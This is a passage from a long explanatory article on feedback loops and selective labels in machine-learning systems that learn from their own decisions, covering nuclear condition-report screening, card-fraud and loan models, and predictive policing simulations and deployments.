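| Retrain a model | Consulted | Accountable | Informed | Responsible |
| Change the confidence threshold | Consulted | Responsible | Informed | Consulted |
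| Start or stop the system | Consulted | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted |
| Update the system | Informed | Consulted | Responsible | Accountable |

The developers retrain the classifier, the programme team is accountable for the retraining, and the committee has a say in it. Including the committee is sensible because its members are the most likely to know that a procedure has changed or that a batch of labels is unreliable.

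The rest of the table is less clear. Nobody is accountable for changing the threshold, which determines how many reports people see. The developers are accountable for system updates, and the programme team is only consulted. If a plant installs a retrained model as a routine update, it is unclear which row applies. The table also has no task for setting the manual sampling rate and no column for a quality-assurance group. EPRI presents it only as a starting point, and a plant that adopts it should probably fill these gaps first. Otherwise the team that benefits from the saved labour might also decide, without outside review, how much of it to use for checking the system.

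### What the utilities were doing

EPRI's guide includes a survey of eight unnamed utilities. Utilities B, C and F did not reply and had published nothing. The information on the other five comes from questionnaires and public presentations.

| Utility | Use of AI in the corrective action programme |
|---|---|
| A | Equipment-failure reviews in operation since late 2019; screening pilot planned for early 2022 |
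| D | Screening recommendations in operation since 2020 |
| E | Screening pilot in 2020; about 79% accuracy, too low to automate |
| G | All trend codes automated; about 20% of reports screened automatically |
| H | Still planning |

Utility G had automated the most. It processes about 20,000 reports a year and set up its own data science team in 2017. Its system has assigned all trend codes since mid-2019. For screening, the system only made recommendations from autumn 2019 until summer 2021, when the utility let it decide some reports alone under conservative rules. By the time of the survey, it was deciding about 20% of all reports, or roughly 4,000 a year, "while maintaining 100% accuracy" on severity. The programme's managers were satisfied and wanted to automate more.

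That 100% is difficult to assess because EPRI doesn't explain how the utility measured it. The system decides the easiest reports, so its error rate may be very low. But the figure would be better than EPRI's estimate for human screeners, and a utility would also get 100% if it counted only the errors that somebody noticed. Automated reports at Utility G go on to a management review, where managers can catch mistakes. But a manager who sees a completed form isn't checking it independently, and EPRI found no specific quality-control methods at any of the utilities. Most relied on experts who still reviewed almost all of the system's output as part of normal screening.

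EPRI also states that every system in the survey lacked monitoring, but its entry on Utility A describes monitoring as in place for the equipment-failure reviews. EPRI may mean that nobody monitored these systems to the standard of other essential company software. It calls monitoring critical in one place, but elsewhere says that plants can save money by leaving it out and that the risks, if properly mitigated, are "not excessive". The saving would be small, since EPRI estimates that monitoring with open-source tools costs about $8,500 a year, compared with $520,000 to build a screening system.

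The absence of documented incidents is less reassuring because monitoring was lacking. Utility A was already retraining its model on new data, and it is unclear from the survey whether it excluded automated records. If it had included them by mistake, no one could have detected this from its stored labels.

The survey also shows that it can be hard to tell which labels came from people. Utility D's system recommended a priority, a severity and an owner for each report. After further training, it got both priority and severity right in 80% of cases. From August 2020 the committee graded the system's output "by exception", which presumably means that people stepped in only where they disagreed, and the utility dropped the committee's meeting. If nobody objects to a recommendation, it is debatable whether a person made the decision. A simple rule to exclude automated records might exclude none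 of these labels.

Utility G faced a milder version of this problem while its system only made recommendations. The committee still decided every report, but the system had already filled in the fields. EPRI values this phase because a plant can measure accuracy by counting how many fields people change. If reviewers accept suggestions without much thought, that count will make the system look more accurate than it is, and the labels that the next model learns from will be biased toward the system's suggestions.

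### What a fully automated field can learn from

People no longer assign any of Utility G's trend codes, so developers who follow EPRI's rule and exclude all automated records have no new training data for this field. They can keep retraining on codes from before mid-2019, but the model will learn nothing about what has happened since.

Staff sometimes correct a code later, which provides another source of human labels. EPRI recommends saving a copy of each report when the system makes its decision, so that developers can compare it with the final version. But people correct a code only when they notice a mistake and care enough to fix it, so an unchanged code may be right or may never have been checked. If developers train only on the corrections, their data contains only the model's mistakes. Counting every unchanged code as correct would put the automated records back into the training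 data.

Data from other plants may also help, since the survey suggests that models improve when they train on varied data, even from outside the utility. But if the other plants automate the same field, their records have the same problem. The most reliable option is to pay people to recode a random sample of reports. For Utility G, a 5% sample would be about 1,000 reports a year.

EPRI accepts full automation of trend codes on the grounds that mistakes do little harm. That is probably true of a wrong code on one report, but analysts use trend codes to find patterns across many reports, and a feedback loop skews errors in the same direction. If the system consistently files early signs of one kind of valve failure under a general maintenance code, analysts may never see the trend.

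The codes also change. When the industry replaced its 2013 set in 2019, some old codes could be translated directly, some split into several, and some of the new codes had no old equivalent. EPRI calls these the hardest case, because no old report carries them and people may have to evaluate every record. A plant that has stopped coding by hand would first have to find someone who still knows how to do it.

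### Plants and the regulator in 2025 and 2026

Interest in these systems has continued since the survey, but there is little public evidence of how widely plants use them. In 2023, NEI described models that Xcel Nuclear had developed to identify, screen and help resolve problems in its reports. Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) listed automation of corrective action programmes under recent research. Its examples of technology the industry had already deployed were mobile tools for carrying out work and software for planning maintenance.

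Idaho National Laboratory (2024) estimated that AI could save $14.5 million per reactor unit per year across the whole work management process. Screening accounted for $0.88 million of this, more than half of what screening currently costs. No plant had achieved these savings.

Vendors' figures are no more conclusive. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* estimates that a plant that receives about 40 reports a day and spends 15 minutes screening each could save about 1,800 hours a year by automating half of them, but the 50% is an assumption. Jensen Hughes' *Data Advisr™ AI-Driven Maintenance + CR Processing for Nuclear Facilities* advertises that a competing product cuts review time by "up to 80%". The consultancy ScottMadden is more cautious, reporting that AI projects are widespread in the industry but only a small group has reached everyday production work. It treats a reduction in manual screening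 of condition reports as a test of whether AI is changing how plants work. Since EPRI's survey, plants do not seem to have published comparable figures on how many reports they automate, how many they sample or what they use for retraining.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no specific rule for these classifiers. Its October 2024 review covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and it describes the existing framework as generally sufficient for AI, though some areas need clarification. (The NRC's website now calls AI "super intelligence", which its *Super Intelligence* page attributes to an executive order of 29 September 2026.) Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that an analysis found potential gaps in 71 guides. One type of gap is wording that implies a person will carry out a task, an assumption that no longer holds when screening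 is automated.

In 2022, EPRI expected the regulator to focus on AI that directly affects plant operations, not on administrative work such as screening. International work has so far had a similar focus. Regulators and industry experts tried out a joint approach to AI using real-time plant monitoring as their example, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

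NRC inspectors examine corrective action programmes whether a person or an AI does the screening. Their current instructions, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)*, took effect on 1 September 2026 and don't mention AI. Inspectors check whether a plant finds problems, ranks them correctly and fixes them. They can record an observation if the plant assigns the wrong significance to even one of the most serious conditions. For less serious conditions, they look for repeated examples.

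These inspections could expose a loop because inspectors also look for problems themselves and compare what they find with the plant's records, which gives them labels that don't depend on the classifier. But they see only a small share of the reports. Since May 2026, a special team has visited every three years instead of every two, and the visit now lasts one week. A plant with 10,000 reports a year will produce 30,000 between team visits. During that time, inspectors study seven to nine selected issues a year in depth, review trends twice a year, and look at corrective action during their other inspections.

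The NRC also tells inspectors to choose issues by risk, which is sensible because their time is limited. This makes them less likely to select a report that a classifier has wrongly labeled unimportant, unless they find the leak themselves. If they find several such reports, they have grounds to record a weakness, but the instructions don't tell them to check whether a model assigned the labels or whether the plant has since trained another model on them.

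## Card payments and loans: outcomes the system never sees

Every report in a nuclear plant ends up with a label, even if it is the wrong one, but a payment company gets no label for a payment it blocks. The company learns about fraud mainly from chargebacks, which happen when a cardholder disputes a purchase and the payment processor takes the money back from the shop. A blocked payment can't lead to a dispute, so the company doesn't find out whether the buyer was a thief or the card's owner. Similarly, a lender sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have.

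Selective labels like these make one kind of mistake much easier to learn from than the other. If the system approves a fraudulent payment, a chargeback usually arrives within weeks or months, and the next model can learn from it. If it blocks a legitimate payment, the training data never shows that the decision was wrong. A shop may complain that its regular customers can't pay, but the company still can't tell which other blocked payments were legitimate.

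In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) reject recording every blocked payment as fraud, because a block is evidence only of suspicion. If the company did this, it would also be storing the model's own decisions as the truth, like the plant.

### Retraining on approved cases alone

Leaving the blocked payments out of the training data avoids false labels, but it can make the next model underestimate risk. Suppose 1,000 payments come through an anonymising proxy, a service that hides the buyer's location, and 300 of them are fraudulent. Using the proxy and other signs, the current model blocks 800 payments, including 290 of the frauds. Of the 200 it approves, only 10 are fraudulent. A new model trained on approved payments will estimate the fraud risk of proxy payments at 5%, when the true figure is 30%.

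If the new model then approves more of these payments, fraud rises, and a later model can relearn the danger from the chargebacks. That mistake costs money, but it appears in the data. Nothing in the data shows that 510 of the payments the first model blocked were legitimate.

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, seems to have had this problem in a live system. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat, then a manager there, describes a fraud model that blocked every payment scoring above 50. A year later, Stripe trained a replacement with the same features and algorithm, and it did much worse in testing. Part of that drop may have come from the test data, since the first model had already removed the obvious frauds from it, but the replacement also did badly in production. Manapat concluded that fraudsters adapting couldn't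 explain such a large change. He gives no figures, so the damage from the missing outcomes is hard to estimate.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates lending with 500 batches of artificial loan applicants. In each round, a model chose whom to accept, and the lender learned the outcomes for those people only. It then retrained the model on all the accepted applicants so far. About 1.4% of the loans the model would grant looked bad when the researchers tested it on accepted applicants, compared with about 21% when they tested it on a sample of all applicants.

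A model that could learn from every applicant's outcome would have had a bad-loan rate about six percentage points lower. The simulated lender's model slowly improved as its data grew, whereas the plant's recall in the earlier calculation fell with each retraining. The lender's model still stayed behind the one with full information, and the gap was widest when the lender accepted few applicants.

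Selective labels also affect fairness checks. A lender that wants to know whether it wrongly refuses one group more often than another needs outcomes for refused applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair lending algorithms were for all applicants.

### Letting some blocked payments through

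Stripe's remedy was to approve a small random share of the payments that its model would have blocked, and then wait to see what happened. Manapat explains the method with invented numbers. A system processes a million payments, blocks those with a score above 50, and lets 5% of them through anyway:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
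| Fraudulent among those let through | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each payment | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds in total | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The weights come from inverse-probability weighting. If a payment had a probability *p* of getting through, it counts 1/*p* times:

weight = 1 / *p* = 1 / 0.05 = 20

Each released payment represents itself and 19 similar ones that the system blocked, so the 4,000 observed frauds represent about 80,000. Recall is therefore 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%. Without this weighting, the company would calculate 4,000 / 14,000 and conclude that its model catches only 29% of fraud.

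The release also shows how many good customers the system turns away, which chargebacks cannot reveal. Of the 5,000 released payments, 1,000 were legitimate, so the model would block about 20,000 legitimate payments in all.

The next model trains with the same weights. Fraud makes up 1.5% of the payments with known outcomes, but 9% once each released payment counts 20 times. (The real share is much lower, at about one payment in 1,000 according to Stripe's *How we built it*.) The arithmetic is the same as for the plant's 5% manual sample, but here the label comes from a real-world event instead of a reviewer.

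The company in the example loses money on the 4,000 frauds it knowingly accepts. Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately lets through. If the million payments are one month's business and each fraud costs $50, that budget covers 200 frauds. The company could then release only 250 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments, and each would count 400 times.

Large weights make the estimates less reliable. If each of *N* frauds has the same independent chance *p* of getting through, the typical error in the estimated total, as a share of that total, is:

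relative error = √((1 − *p*) / (*N* × *p*))

With the 80,000 frauds in Manapat's example, this gives:

| Probability of release | Weight | Frauds let through | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 4,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.25% | 400 | 200 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 8 | 35% |

A company can reduce the cost by varying the probability of releasing each payment. Manapat recommends releasing many payments that score just above the threshold, where the model is unsure, and very few that score near 100, which are almost certainly fraudulent. In his examples, a payment that scores 55 has a 30% chance of release, one that scores 65 has a 20% chance, and one that scores 100 might have a one in 10,000 chance. Tax and colleagues describe similar strategies that favour payments where a mistake would cost little or the model is uncertain.

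When Stripe first tracked precision and recall this way in production, over a rolling 90-day window, the estimates were unstable. Single payments with very high scores each counted as thousands, so the estimates moved sharply whenever one entered or left the window. Letting through fewer high-scoring payments reduces fraud losses but makes the estimates less stable. Training has the same problem. Tax and colleagues warn that removing bias from the data almost always makes a model's predictions more variable, sometimes so much that the model does worse on new cases.

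The company can also use the weighted records to test rules it has never applied. Manapat gives an example with two released payments, a legitimate one with a weight of 4 and a fraudulent one with a weight of 5. If the system blocks everything above 50, its precision is 5/9, or 56%. Only the fraudulent payment scored above 62, so blocking everything above 62 would have raised precision to 100% and caught just as much fraud. Two payments are too few to prove anything, but a company with millions of records can test many new models and thresholds this way.

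To calculate the weights, the company has to store each payment's score, release probability, and original and final decisions. It also has to decide what counts as one case, because a thief whose card is declined will often try again. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of being released, someone who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. The method also requires cases to be independent, and these attempts wouldn't be. Manapat's solution is to release or block a whole payment session together.

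### Guessing what refused borrowers would have done

Random release is harder to justify for loans, since each one is larger than a typical card payment and a borrower who can't repay is left with the debt. Lenders have therefore tried to fill in the missing outcomes by calculation, which the credit industry calls reject inference. There are several ways to do it:

- Treat every refused applicant as a bad risk.
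- Let the current model label them, which is the plant's loop again.
- Group refused applicants by score, assume a somewhat higher default rate than for accepted people with the same score, and assign labels at random in that proportion. This is called parcelling.
- Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones.
- Model the lender's decision and the repayment together, as the economist James Heckman proposed, to allow for reasons that the data don't contain.

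Most of these methods assume that the recorded features explain who was refused. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", though the refusals are not random. It fails if a loan officer turns down an applicant because of a court judgment that isn't among the model's features. Accepted applicants who look identical in the data may then be safer than the refused ones. Parcelling can allow for this difference, but only if someone guesses its size correctly. A lender usually can't tell from its own data whether the assumption holds.

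Weighting also needs at least a few accepted applicants of every kind. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines applications to the US lender LendingClub from 2012, of which 53,367 led to loans and 337,277 were rejected. About 46% of applicants had a credit score below 660, and none of them got a loan. The weight is one divided by the probability of approval, so it can't be calculated for this group. Any estimate of how these people would have repaid has to extrapolate from people with better scores.

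To find out whether reject inference works, a lender has to grant some loans regardless of score. The online lender Monedo did this in Spain, granting 1,967 loans at random. Of these, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of loans to applicants accepted in the usual way. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) appears to use the same data, so it does not count as a second experiment.

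The model was therefore useful, but it also rejected people who would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's past acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. If the random sample is representative of those applicants, between 16% and 27% of the people Monedo rejected would have repaid.

They then trained models with different treatments of the refused applicants and tested them on the random loans. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepted the best 20% to 40% of applicants:

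| Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Label all of them bad | 31.4% |
| Label them with the current model | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Heckman's method | 23.8% |
| Weight similar accepted applicants | 23.5% |
| Self-labelling with precautions | 22.1% |

Most of the methods made little difference, and some did harm. The researchers' own method did best. It leaves out the refused applicants who are least like the accepted ones, because the model's guesses about them are unreliable, and the most similar ones, because they add little. A simple model labels some of the rest, marking more as bad risks than as good ones, and a more powerful model learns from the result. Even so, the gain was under two percentage points.

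Kozodoi and colleagues gained more from better testing than from better training. They give each refused applicant a random outcome based on an earlier risk score, test the new model on all applicants, and average the results over many repetitions. This cut the typical error in the predicted bad-loan rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the money on each default, they estimate an extra profit of $2.97 per loan from better training and $29.27 from using the better test to choose how many applicants to accept. They calculated these profits rather than taking them from Monedo's accounts. The average loan amount comes from US statistics, though Kozodoi and colleagues say that both it and the loss rate reflect Monedo's business history.

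The default rates on the random loans are the strongest evidence here on what a lender misses, because they are real outcomes. But they come from one lender, which the researchers had worked with or for. The researchers also couldn't test repeated retraining on the real loans, so their evidence on how the loop develops comes only from the simulation.

When loan officers make the decisions, a lender may be able to learn from their disagreements without deliberately approving some applicants at random. If applications reach strict and lenient officers more or less by chance, the lenient officers' approvals show whether people the strict officers would refuse repay their loans. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tests methods based on this idea on 10,459 approved home-loan applications, after hiding some of the outcomes. A lender that uses one model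 for every application has no disagreements to learn from.

### Payment companies in 2026

Payment companies are still working on the problem. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at eBay to learn from blocked payments without releasing any. The training data for February 2026 contained about 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments with unknown outcomes.

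The researchers had a language model write the rule that rewards or penalises a small fraud model during training. For approved payments, the reward depends on whether the payment was really fraudulent. For blocked payments, it depends mainly on whether the small model's output matches eBay's newest risk score. They had expected the rule to compare that score with the older ones behind the original block, but the version they selected doesn't use the older scores.

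The systems were compared on records from April to July 2026, with each set to catch 80% of fraud by value. Of the money the new method blocked, 55% was fraudulent, compared with 50% for the same approach trained only on approved payments and 47% for eBay's existing score. The new method's advantage over the approved-only version was uneven. When the systems had to catch 90% of fraud, the approved-only version did better in three of the four months.

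The test used stored records, so it doesn't show how the system would affect live payments. Precision can only be calculated where outcomes are known, which presumably limits the test to payments that eBay had approved. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the new model classifies blocked payments correctly. Qu and colleagues say that essentially all supervised fraud models train on approved payments, so the risk score used in place of labels for blocked payments may also be unreliable for them. They warn that their method can pass on the old system's bias and advise against treating the method's rewards as ground truth.

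*SR-Fraud* (2026), which tests a fraud detector built on a language model, has a similar limit. Earlier checks had allowed all 16,140 payments in its test set, including 813 confirmed frauds. The test can therefore show how well the detector finds fraud that those checks missed, but not how many payments they blocked by mistake.

### Releasing a payment or asking an investigator

Many companies employ fraud investigators, who could label blocked payments instead of the company letting any through. This avoids losses from fraud the company would otherwise allow. It can also be faster, since an investigation takes between a few minutes and a few days, while a chargeback can take weeks. But investigators' time is limited, and Tax and colleagues note that investigators miss some fraud because it is well hidden or they lack the time to look properly.

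An investigator's label is also an opinion, usually based on much of the same data the model used. Investigators who see the model's score may go along with it, as the plant's committee might. Showing them the reasons behind the score may not help. Tax and colleagues cite a study that found no strong evidence that such explanations made investigators faster or more accurate.

A company that wants to stop fraud will send investigators the most suspicious payments, but it learns little from those labels about the doubtful payments near the threshold. If it instead picks blocked payments at random and records each one's probability of being picked, it can weight the investigators' labels just as it would weight chargebacks. The weighting corrects for how the company selected the cases, but not for investigators' mistakes.

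Investigators are much less useful for loans. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between labels that exist but stay hidden and labels that are created only if the person is accepted. A stolen card is stolen whether or not the payment goes through, so an investigator who contacts the owner may find out. No one can look up whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A loan officer can only make another prediction, and the lender has to grant the loan to learn the answer.

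Labels from released payments can also be wrong, because a cardholder has to notice a fraudulent charge and dispute it. Still, they provide an independent check on the investigators. A payment company could ask investigators to judge a random set of blocked payments without seeing the score, release some of those payments regardless of their judgments, and compare the judgments with the chargebacks. If the investigators are accurate, the company can rely on them for more of its labels and let less fraud through.

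## Police patrols: data collected only where the system sends people

A police force has no list of the crimes it missed, whereas a payment company has a list of the payments it blocked and can go back and investigate one. A drug deal leaves no record if nobody calls the police about it and no officer sees it.

Place-based crime forecasting is software that estimates where crime is most likely, so that a police force can send patrols there. The best-known product is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011. It marks squares of 500 by 500 feet on a map for each shift, and the company advises officers to spend their free time in them. The method comes from a model of earthquake aftershocks, and it estimates the crime rate in a square at time *t* as:

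rate(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the square's usual crime rate, and the sum runs over the past crimes recorded there, at times *tᵢ*. Each one temporarily raises the estimate. *θ* is how many further crimes a crime tends to trigger, and *ω* is how quickly the effect fades. The formula needs only the type, place and time of each crime.

Crimes reach the police database in two ways. The public reports some, such as car thefts, which most people report when they want to claim insurance. Officers on patrol discover others, including most of the drug possession that comes to light. People can report crimes from anywhere in the city, but officers can discover them only where they patrol. If forecasts decide where officers go, and their discoveries go into the next forecast, the result is a feedback loop.

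### A simulation with Oakland's drug crimes

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this idea on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined an artificial population that matched the city's residents with a 2011 national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

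They then ran PredPol's published algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The algorithm only reproduced a pattern already in the records. There was no feedback loop yet, because the forecasts had no effect on those records.

To add the feedback loop to their simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crimes in the squares they were sent to, and added these extra crimes to the data used for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and untargeted squares then grew larger than it had without the extra crimes. The simulation shows what would follow if patrols found more crime, but it is not evidence that they do.

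Critics objected that people don't always use drugs where they live, which would make the estimated map of drug use wrong. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights group where she worked, Lum replies that about 65% of the incidents were for possession and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors. More importantly, the loop doesn't depend on that map, because extra discoveries in the targeted squares would make the records unrepresentative even if they were representative at the start.

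### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, replaced the city with something simple enough to prove theorems about. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each day goes like this:

1. The department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back.
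2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the department adds another ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

These rules are generous to the system, since the officer is equally observant everywhere and has no prejudices.

Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, but 60% of the balls are red. The officer spends about 60% of days in A and makes about 60% of the discoveries there, so about 60% of the new balls are red. Nothing pulls the share back towards 50%. Chance moves the share at first, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills up, so it eventually settles.

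The share of red balls settles at a random value that follows a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of two identical districts will end up with more than 90% of the patrols.

When the system starts with a long history of records, new data hardly changes how it splits patrols between areas. The two Oakland areas with the most drug records had 609 and 379 of them. If their true crime rates were equal, the first would still keep receiving about 62% of the patrols, give or take a couple of percentage points, because it started with more records. An officer who chose between the two areas by tossing a fair coin would soon find that their crime rates were the same.

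Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each district's share of crime, which would give B 52.4%. If A's current share of patrols is *x*, its expected share of new records is:

0.10*x* / (0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*))

After 500 visits to each district, the officer has found about 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. B's share of these new records is 52.4%, exactly as it should be. But if the next round of patrols follows these records, B gets more visits as well as more crime per visit, and its share of discoveries rises to 54.8%. Each round multiplies the ratio of B's patrols to A's by 1.1, and this continues until A gets none. For a system that learns only from the previous round's discoveries, the expected shares are:

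| Round | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 1st | 50% |
| 2nd | 52% |
| 3rd | 55% |
| 11th | 72% |
| 24th | 90% |
| 51st | 99% |

With quarterly retraining, B would reach 90% in a little under six years.

Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn that keeps every ball also ends up sending all patrols to B, but only in the very long run. Ignoring random variation, the number of balls for B grows as the number for A to the power of 1.1. If the urn starts with one ball for each district, A will have about 3.5 billion by the time B's share reaches 90%. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, A will have nine. For two districts this similar, old records and early luck would matter far more in any realistic period than the small difference in crime.

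Discarding records over time speeds up the process. In a simulation with Oakland's figures, Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They compared the area with the most drug records to a randomly chosen one. Based on estimates of drug use, the area with the most records should have received 61% of the patrols. Over 1,000 days, the simulated department moved towards sending all its patrols there.

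### Discounting discoveries where patrols are frequent

The remedy that Ensign and colleagues propose is to throw away some of the discoveries from the district that gets more patrols. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball, and it adds the new record only if the two colours differ. If 90% of the balls are red, it therefore discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. With 1,000 visits and a crime rate of 10% in both districts, this gives:

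| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 10 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9 |

The new records show that the districts are equal, although they were patrolled unequally. Discarding records like this serves much the same purpose as the inverse-probability weighting that Stripe used for released payments. A department could do it without the vendor's help by filtering the data before it reaches the software. In simulations of PredPol itself, the filtered forecasts were still noisy but stayed around the correct share, while the unfiltered forecasts varied wildly from one run to the next.

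Like the weighting of payments and loans, this method requires a department to know how likely it was to patrol each place, and it fails for squares that officers never visit. It also does not correct for how officers behave once they arrive. If they search more people in A than in B, they will find more crime per visit to A, and the filtered records will still show A as the worse district.

Crimes reported by the public weaken the loop because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove it completely. However, the improvement is large if reports count as much as discoveries and reflect the true crime rates. Solving their equation for crime rates of 10% and 11% gives district B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, instead of 100%. For the Oakland pair, the busier area gets about 66% of patrols, compared with the correct share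 of 61%.

### The vendor's defence

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, defended the company by telling The Markup, for its 2021 article *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, that it used crimes "as reported to the police by the victims themselves". He also said that PredPol advised police departments not to predict drug offences and other crimes that depend on officers' discretion.

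The reporters, who worked with the news site Gizmodo, found that practice was different. Departments automatically sent the software crime reports, and police and outside experts said these included incidents reported by officers. Four agencies used PredPol to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021. The advice may have been fairly recent, since a company statement quoted in Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013) listed drug crime among the crimes PredPol predicted. According to Upturn's *Predictive Policing Systems*, almost no other vendors specified which crime data they used or whether it included arrests.

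Crime reports from the public are also biased. The Markup cites federal statistics for 2020 in which victims reported only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes. People who earned $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those who earned $25,000 or less. Police who followed forecasts based on these reports would therefore patrol poorer areas more than crime alone would justify. This bias would create a feedback loop only if the patrols changed how often people call the police.

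### The trial in Los Angeles

The main field evidence supporting the vendor comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrest records from the trial. The Markup describes the research as the work of PredPol's founders.

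In a study by Brantingham and colleagues, an algorithm and a human analyst each drew up a daily map with 20 squares to patrol, and officers received one of the two at random. The officers didn't know where their map came from. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, using reported crimes rather than arrests. The researchers compared 510 days, leaving out those when the analyst was absent.

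Brantingham and colleagues found that the proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts' maps. Total arrests on the algorithm's days were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Inside the squares marked on the maps, however, officers made about twice as many arrests with the algorithm's maps as with the analysts'. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

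This adjustment is reasonable if victims report nearly all of the crimes. If officers discover many of them, extra patrols raise both recorded crimes and arrests, and the ratio between them can stay the same.

The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, who probably relied on much of the same data. If the department already arrested too many people from one group, patrols following either map could have continued the pattern equally. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether arrests were already biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest, and they warn that the result may not hold for a system that forecasts drug crime or learns from arrests.

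The experiment also did not test the feedback loop. The maps alternated at random, so crimes recorded on both kinds of day presumably entered the same database, and any distortion that built up over months would have affected both maps. A test would need separate areas that each followed one method for a long time, with separate records for each area. The algorithm also learned from reported crimes, the case where Ensign and colleagues' model predicts the weakest loop.

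Brantingham and colleagues estimated that crime in the trial fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but they say the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, instead presents the 7.4% as the algorithm's advantage over the analysts and calls it significant.

### Evidence from real deployments

The Markup and Gizmodo found 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 US agencies on an unsecured server, the largest public collection of such a system's recommendations. In most places, the neighbourhoods with the most forecasts had more black and Latino residents than average. They also had more arrests per person in all 11 places that supplied arrest data. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would higher crime or long-standing police habits.

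It is mostly unknown whether officers followed the forecasts, because nearly every department refused to release that information. In its methodology, The Markup (2021) reports that officers in Plainfield, New Jersey, responded to fewer than 2% of forecasts, according to logs that may have been incomplete. In Los Angeles, officers spent less than a minute at most of the forecast locations. Arrest rates in forecast areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 1% of Plainfield's forecasts matched a reported crime. Any feedback loop in Plainfield was probably weak, because forecasts that officers mostly ignore can't distort the records much.

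The case of Elgin, Illinois, comes closer to a feedback loop. Police made 121 arrests at one low-income housing complex in less than three years, many for domestic abuse and some for trespassing. The deputy chief said that these incidents, along with emergency calls, fed PredPol's algorithm, which predicted crimes there every day, so at least one department's arrests did reach the system. But he also said that officers were there because of other police programmes, not the forecasts. The department later stopped using the software.

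Nobody seems to have traced the whole loop in a working police force, from a forecast that sent an officer somewhere, through what the officer found, to a later forecast that was higher as a result. The literature can give a different impression. Ensign and colleagues write that researchers have "empirically shown" such systems to be susceptible to runaway loops, but their evidence is Lum and Isaac's simulation. Veprikov and colleagues then cite Ensign and colleagues as having "documented" a loop in which a predictive policing system changes the incident data. The two cited studies established that the loop follows from certain assumptions. The lack of field evidence doesn't prove that the loop is rare, because the departments that could have tested for it kept their patrol data private or never collected it properly.

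### Why checking each forecast doesn't reveal the loop

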